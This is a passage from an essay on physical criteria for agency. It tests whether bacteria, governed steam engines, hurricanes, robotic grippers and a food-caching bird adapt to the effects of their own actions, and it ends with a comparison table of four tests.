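Some evidence suggests that a bacterium's responses aren't closely tied to their effects on it. AZoLifeSciences' *How Microbes Use Opposing Signals To Catch Moving Nutrients* (2026) notes that substances *E. coli* can digest may repel it, and that another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, may move toward harmful ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Costs and Benefits of Motility in E. coli* (2020), *E. coli* also puts resources into swimming in advance, and puts in more when food is poor, even where there is no gradient to follow and swimming doesn't help it. This may be useful over many generations, but the cell doesn't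 stop when it gets no benefit.

More favourable evidence comes from a study, reported by the news site The Microbiologist, that tracked single *E. coli* cells as nutrient levels around them switched between high and low. The cells adjusted their growth according to the pattern of changes they had already experienced, and those used to rapid changes adapted better than those from more stable conditions. Watt's governor can't do this, because its response doesn't change with experience. But the study only shows cells responding to a different pattern of inputs, not to a change in what their own actions achieve.

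In a thought experiment, a chamber raises the sugar level whenever a cell tumbles and lowers it whenever the cell runs. An animal that could learn from results would soon tumble all the time. A cell following its usual rule, to run while sugar rises and tumble when it falls, would alternate between tumbling until the sugar rose and running until it fell. It would do better than the engine with the reversed linkage, which goes straight to full steam. But the cell's rule would not change, so it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test.

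The cell arguably does adapt, because it stops running as soon as running goes badly. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* quotes the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something and that the important question is what it is adaptive *to*. The cell adapts to falling sugar and the governor to rising speed, but neither seems to adapt to a change in the effects of its own movements.

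MacDermott and colleagues would probably say that a cell and a person differ in the timescale on which they adapt. They borrow a classification from Dennett, who distinguishes agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. Under this classification, bacteria are agents that adapt by evolution, and so are governors, unless we require that the lineage correct itself without outside help. That requirement would separate bacteria from engines, because only bacteria reproduce, but it has nothing to do with how a single cell uses its information.

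The test also admits machines that don't maintain themselves. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* describes robotic grippers that change their policy to compensate when a part responds less well to commands. Such a gripper adapts to a change in the effects of its own actions, which a bacterium may never do. But unlike the gripper, which builds none of its own parts, the bacterium builds nearly everything it is made of. Requiring both abilities would probably exclude the bacterium, which most physical definitions of agency are meant to include.

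### Five systems and four tests

The table applies four tests to five systems. "Information flow" means that one part of a system becomes correlated with the surroundings or with another part, and that this correlation then affects what the system does.

| System | Irreversibility | Information flow | Scrambling test | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare steam engine | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
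| Governed steam engine | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Hurricane | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Bacterium that steers by sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes, when food is scarce | Yes |
| Food-caching bird | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless every cache is full | Yes |

- **Bare engine, information flow.** The "information rate" that Leighton and colleagues assign to such an engine is only entropy expressed in bits.
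- **Governed engine, scrambling test.** The result depends on how long we scramble the link and how dangerous a wrong valve setting is.
- **Hurricane, information flow.** A hurricane's strength carries information about the sea and affects how much heat it draws next, but the heat that carries this information is also its fuel, so it is unclear whether the information does anything separate.
- **Hurricane, scrambling test.** The result depends on the timescale and on whether the comparison includes land as well as warm sea.
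- **Hurricane, self-maintenance.** A hurricane helps to keep itself going but lacks an organism's closure of constraints.
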